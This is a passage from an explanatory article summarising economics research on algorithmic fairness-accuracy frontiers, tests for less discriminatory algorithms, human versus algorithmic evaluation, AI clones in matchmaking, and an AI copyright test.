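Liang and colleagues applied this to US college admissions. Their July 2023 draft described *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* as pending before the Supreme Court, but the Court had ruled against Harvard on June 29, 2023. Liu and Molinari note in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) that the decision ruled out the use of race in college admissions. The argument that banning test scores hurts every designer therefore no longer applies to racial groups. A university that cares enough about equal errors may now do best to ignore the scores, while one that cares mainly about accuracy may still want them. The argument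 could still hold for groups not based on race, such as income groups. The model also leaves out test-optional policies and unequal access to the tests.

### Can it be fair to harm both groups?

Many people would object to any idea of fairness that approves of guessing at random for every patient. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) raised a similar concern about popular fairness measures. It found that algorithms rated "more fair" can leave the vulnerable groups they are meant to help worse off.

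Liang and colleagues reply that they take no position on which preferences are right and want to cover the range of views that designers may hold in practice. They cite an experiment in which 31 percent of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less. This does not answer the moral objection, but the objection barely weakens the results about bans, because a ban that hurts every designer in the class also hurts those who would never accept higher errors for both groups. A reader who rejects such choices can ignore the part of the frontier where both errors rise together.

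Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether common fairness rules would appeal to someone behind a "veil of ignorance", who does not yet know which group they will belong to. Someone in this position who dislikes risk will prefer outcomes in which neither group does very badly.

A hypothetical hospital knows only which of two groups each patient belongs to. In the first group, 80 percent of patients need treatment, and in the second, 20 percent do. A rule called equalized odds requires patients with the same medical need to have the same chance of treatment in both groups. The hospital can obey it only by treating both groups at the same rate, which makes its decisions right for an average of 50 percent of patients across the two groups. Someone behind the veil of ignorance would rather treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second, which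 is right for 80 percent of each. A slightly looser rule would still forbid this choice, because the choice treats equally sick people in the two groups as differently as possible.

If the designer counts all mistakes equally, the group errors are (0.20, 0.20), and no other algorithm can lower either error or the gap between them. Yet every sick person in the second group goes without treatment. An algorithm can therefore be on the fairness-accuracy frontier for one choice of losses and still break a fairness rule that many people find compelling.

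Liang and Lu prove that any designer who follows equalized odds, or one of three similar rules, would choose differently from any designer behind the veil for at least one population, though the two may agree about others. They conclude that the statistical rules need a different justification, not that the rules are wrong. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023), Patty and Penn also found that statistical and welfare-based ideas of fairness are disconnected in theory, but they identified conditions under which equal error rates coincide with a welfare standard called envy-freeness.

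### Testing real algorithms

A designer would need to know how covariates, outcomes and groups are related in the whole population to locate the frontier exactly, but in practice she has only a sample. Liu and Molinari, two Cornell economists not involved in the original paper, developed a way to estimate the frontier from a sample. They also provide tests of whether banning an input is optimal and whether a given algorithm is on the frontier, and a way to estimate that algorithm's distance from the fairest point.

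*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower question that often matters in court. Under US federal law, an algorithm that harms one protected group more than another may still be permissible if it serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. The paper provides a test for whether such an alternative exists. The test is more flexible than estimating the whole frontier because the analyst can measure fairness and accuracy in different ways and can limit the search to algorithms that an organization could use, such as those that admit a fixed number of people.

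The analyst uses part of the data to find a promising alternative and the rest to check whether it is more accurate for both groups and fairer. All three improvements must be statistically significant. A critic of the algorithm could cheat by splitting the data repeatedly until one split gave the desired result. Auerbach and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the procedure over many splits and concluding that an improvement exists only if the median p-value is below half the usual threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no improvement existed.) They prove that this makes cheating harder if there are enough splits.

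Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile. Earlier research had found that Black and White patients with the same score differed substantially in their actual health risks. Auerbach and colleagues found that a simple linear rule could be both fairer and more accurate, so on these measures the hospital could not have defended the disparity as necessary for accurate predictions. Fairness could improve greatly without any loss of accuracy, but they could not establish that accuracy could improve greatly without a loss of fairness.

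## When do her models favor people over AI systems?

A hospital's algorithm uses the same set of inputs for every patient, but a doctor can consider other information. If a patient with dizziness and an electrolyte imbalance mentions that he is fasting, the doctor will interpret both symptoms differently. An algorithm with no input for fasting cannot take it into account.

In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) asked how much this flexibility is worth. In a later paper, Liang asked a related question about people who let AI copies of themselves search for a partner or a job. Both papers appeared at the EC conference in 2025, according to dblp.

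### A long fixed list or a short conversation

In the first model, each patient has many yes-or-no covariates, which together determine how ill he is. The doctor and the algorithm both see the standard ones, such as symptoms and test results. The algorithm also sees a large, fixed share of the nonstandard ones, such as genetic data or readings from a fitness tracker. The doctor sees a smaller share, but a different selection for each patient. Each estimates a patient's outcome as the average among patients who match on the covariates they have seen.

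Iakovlev and Liang favor the doctor by assuming that the conversation reveals the facts that help the patient most and that the doctor takes them at face value. They define the value of context as the patient's gain compared with seeing a doctor who learns no nonstandard covariates. This gain can be large if, for example, a symptom signals illness only in people who are not fasting.

But the patient does not know in advance which facts matter. Iakovlev and Liang assume that he regards the nonstandard covariates as interchangeable and that a longer list of them does not make his illness more predictable overall. They prove that the expected value of context then shrinks to zero as the number of covariates grows.

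Suppose there are 20 nonstandard covariates, and each possible combination is equally likely to mean illness or health. A doctor who can learn up to two of them has 211 possible selections. After any of these, at least 262,144 combinations still fit what she knows. On average, almost exactly half of them mean illness, so even the most revealing selection typically moves her estimate by less than half a percentage point. An algorithm that sees 18 covariates has four combinations left, and its mean squared error is about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the doctor.

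Someone who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore choose the algorithm once there are enough covariates. If the doctor sees 10 percent of them and the algorithm sees 90 percent, 14 covariates are enough under a mild condition on preferences.

In the model, a person who dislikes risk prefers a human evaluator. Suppose an employer pays each worker his estimated productivity. An algorithm with more information spreads wages further apart without raising the average, so a risk-averse worker would rather face a manager who knows less. With enough covariates, he prefers her even if her interview reveals the facts that are worst for him, because she still knows too little to move his wage far from the average.

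The assumption of interchangeable covariates is strong. It implies that two patients who share 19 of the 20 nonstandard covariates are no more likely to have similar outcomes than two who share none. Real patients often know that a particular covariate matters. Someone who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 disaster knows that this raises his risk of thyroid disease, and telling the doctor is useful however many other covariates exist. Iakovlev and Liang show that in such cases their result applies only to the remaining covariates.

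Context can also remain valuable if a conversation can cover everything relevant. An algorithm may detect a disease from scan features that nobody can describe, which gives it an advantage. But if researchers later find a few describable features that contain the same information, a patient could tell a doctor about them.

The model leaves out bias, empathy and the ability to explain a decision. It also assumes that both evaluators use their information correctly. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that language models do. Adding one sentence of context to a product description changed people's judgments of how creative the product was, but had little effect on the models' ratings. This is only indirect evidence, because judging creativity is a different task from diagnosis.

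Chatbots don't fit neatly into the model's distinction between people and AI systems, because they can ask follow-up questions too. Iakovlev and Liang say their result implies that someone who wants accuracy should prefer an algorithm with many fixed inputs to a conversation with ChatGPT that covers fewer. Their model does not include a system that uses many inputs and also adapts its questions.

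### Can a crowd of clones beat two meetings?

Some dating platforms have begun to simulate conversations between AI clones of their users. A platform can compare far more clones than the number of people a user could meet, but each clone is an imperfect copy. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) studied whether searching more candidates can make up for the clones' errors.

She describes a personality by k attributes, such as curiosity, punctuality and sense of humor, so each person is a point in k-dimensional space. The searcher is at the center of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A smaller distance means a better match. A person's clone is their true position plus random noise. The noise is independent across attributes, with the same standard deviation σ in each. In person, the searcher meets a few random people and picks the closest.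 The platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone.

With one attribute, the closest of m people is on average 1/(m + 1) away, so enough meetings can bring the distance as near to zero as the searcher likes. The platform cannot do this, because even when two clones match exactly, errors in the clones may hide a difference between the people. If σ is 0.05, the average true distance behind a perfect clone match is about 0.056, and the average distance to the closest of 17 people is slightly smaller. Liang calls this number of meetings the AI-equivalent sample size, and she proves that it is finite for any number of attributes and any level of noise. The equivalent sample size that she later used for language models counts observations instead of meetings.

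The table gives the average distances that follow from her formulas when σ is 0.05.

| Attributes | One random meeting | Better of two meetings | Perfect clone match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.705 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9988 |

When the number of dimensions, k, is large, almost all of a ball's space is near its surface, so nearly everyone is about equally far from the center. A second meeting then helps only a little, by roughly 1/(2k). But the clones' errors add up across attributes, until a perfect clone match gives almost no information about the two people. Liang proves that the platform's advantage over a random meeting shrinks faster than 1/k, so for large enough k, two meetings beat a search over any number of clones.

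The advantage of two meetings is tiny. With 1,000 attributes, they bring the searcher 0.0003 closer than a perfect clone match does, and neither is much better than a random choice. In the table's setting, two meetings overtake a perfect clone match only at roughly 600 attributes. In Liang's simulations, the crossover comes at about 150, but she reports using a pool of 10,000 candidates, which may contain no near-perfect clone match. (She also reports a noise variance of 0.05, but her result for one attribute fits a standard deviation of 0.05.) Liang revised the paper in January 2026 and kept both main results.

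### What would change the result?

The result depends heavily on how the noise changes with the number of attributes. In the model, σ and the ball's radius stay fixed as attributes are added, so people differ less and less in any single attribute. The standard deviation of one attribute is about 0.29 when there are 10 attributes and 0.03 when there are 1,000, which is less than the clone's error of 0.05. If the combined noise of two clones instead always had half the variance of the attribute itself, then with very many attributes a perfect clone match would be about 0.71 away from the searcher, while the best match from any fixed number of meetings would be close to 1 away. The platform would find the closer match, but it would need a pool that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

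More accurate clones help even in Liang's version. For any fixed number of attributes, the distance between two people whose clones match perfectly falls to zero as the noise disappears. Halving σ from 0.05 to 0.025 would move the crossover from about 600 attributes to about 2,400. A platform with many users may therefore gain more from better clones than from more candidates.

The errors also have to differ between clones. If a language model overstated everyone's agreeableness by the same amount, the error would cancel out when the platform compared two clones. Liang shows that her main results hold whether the platform draws a new clone of the searcher for each encounter or reuses the same one.

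In person, by contrast, the searcher makes no errors. Liang reasons that people know whose company they enjoy better than any machine does. This may be true of a long friendship, but a first date or a job interview could easily mislead someone.

Match quality in the model means similarity. The results also cover someone who prefers opposites, but not preferences that weight some attributes more than others, which Liang leaves to future work. If only a few attributes matter, or a few predict the rest, the effective k is small and the platform can easily do better. She cites studies that suggest compatibility cannot be reduced to a few attributes.

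A searcher could also meet people from a shortlist drawn up by the platform. With ten attributes this should work well, since a good clone match is far closer than a random person. Liang conjectures that when the number of attributes is large, the platform's best m candidates are little better than m random people, so meeting m + 1 random people would be better. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports simulations in which a mix of human and AI screening gave the highest overall welfare, but they concern how firms screen applicants and do not test her conjecture.

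Clones may also copy some people more accurately than others. Liang adds two groups with the same distribution of personalities, but one has shared more data and has more accurate clones. In a very large pool, the platform is more likely to choose someone from this data-rich group. Suppose σ is 0.05 for the data-rich group and the searcher, and 0.10 for the data-poor group. The chance of a data-rich match is about 50 percent with 10 attributes but 93 percent with 100. The searcher benefits, because a close clone match is more reliable for a data-rich person. Liang warns that people could lose opportunities just because AI systems represent them poorly.

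None of this establishes how well current products work. *Who are you?* (2026) describes how researchers build clones from interviews, public writing or surveys, and how some check them against the person's own survey answers and choices in economic games. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes a clone's likeness to a particular person from its general likeness to a human, and argues that the existing evidence covers the two very unevenly. Liang's model depends on likeness to the particular person. To apply the model to a real service, researchers would need to measure the clones' errors across the attributes that matter for a match.

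The platform in Liang's model makes mistakes but shares the searcher's goal. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies reliance on an AI whose alignment with the user's aims is unknown. In that setting, more information increases both the possible benefit and harm.

### What has she said about regulation?

Liang's public views on AI regulation come mainly from her papers and her talks about them. In April 2026, she gave a talk at MIT, *AI Clones and Creations*, on the economic and regulatory implications of AI systems that imitate people and creative works. She warns about inequality in her paper on AI clones but proposes no rules there, and her clearest proposal concerns copyright.

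Under current law, an AI output infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to protected parts of an existing work, and style is not protected. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) argue that this test does not suit systems that can imitate a style without copying any text. Their example is a ChatGPT passage that readers would recognize as an imitation of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, although it does not appear in the novel. They propose that an output should count as infringing on a work if the AI could not have generated it without that work in its training data.

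In their model, each work is a point in space. Suppose four works lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 10, and an AI can blend them to produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10, it could produce nothing above 5, so every output above 5 infringes on that work. Outputs below 1 infringe on the work at 0. Everything from 1 to 5 is permissible, because the AI could still produce it after losing any one work.

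This test allows even an exact copy of the work at 5, since the AI could reach it by blending the others. Liang and Lu accept allowing outputs that closely resemble existing works. The test removes only one work at a time, so the AI might still learn a style that runs through many of an author's books from those that remain. Defenders of current law object to protecting style at all, because it could give creators control over broad areas of creative work and discourage others from building on what they made.

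Liang and Lu also ask what happens as the training data grow. If new works very rarely differ much from typical ones, almost everything the AI can generate eventually becomes permissible, because it no longer depends on any single work. If highly unusual works keep appearing often enough, some outputs may always depend on one creator, and the rule can keep restricting what the AI produces. They cite evidence that a few successes account for most film revenue and academic citations. But that evidence measures rewards, and a film can earn a lot while being similar to other films.
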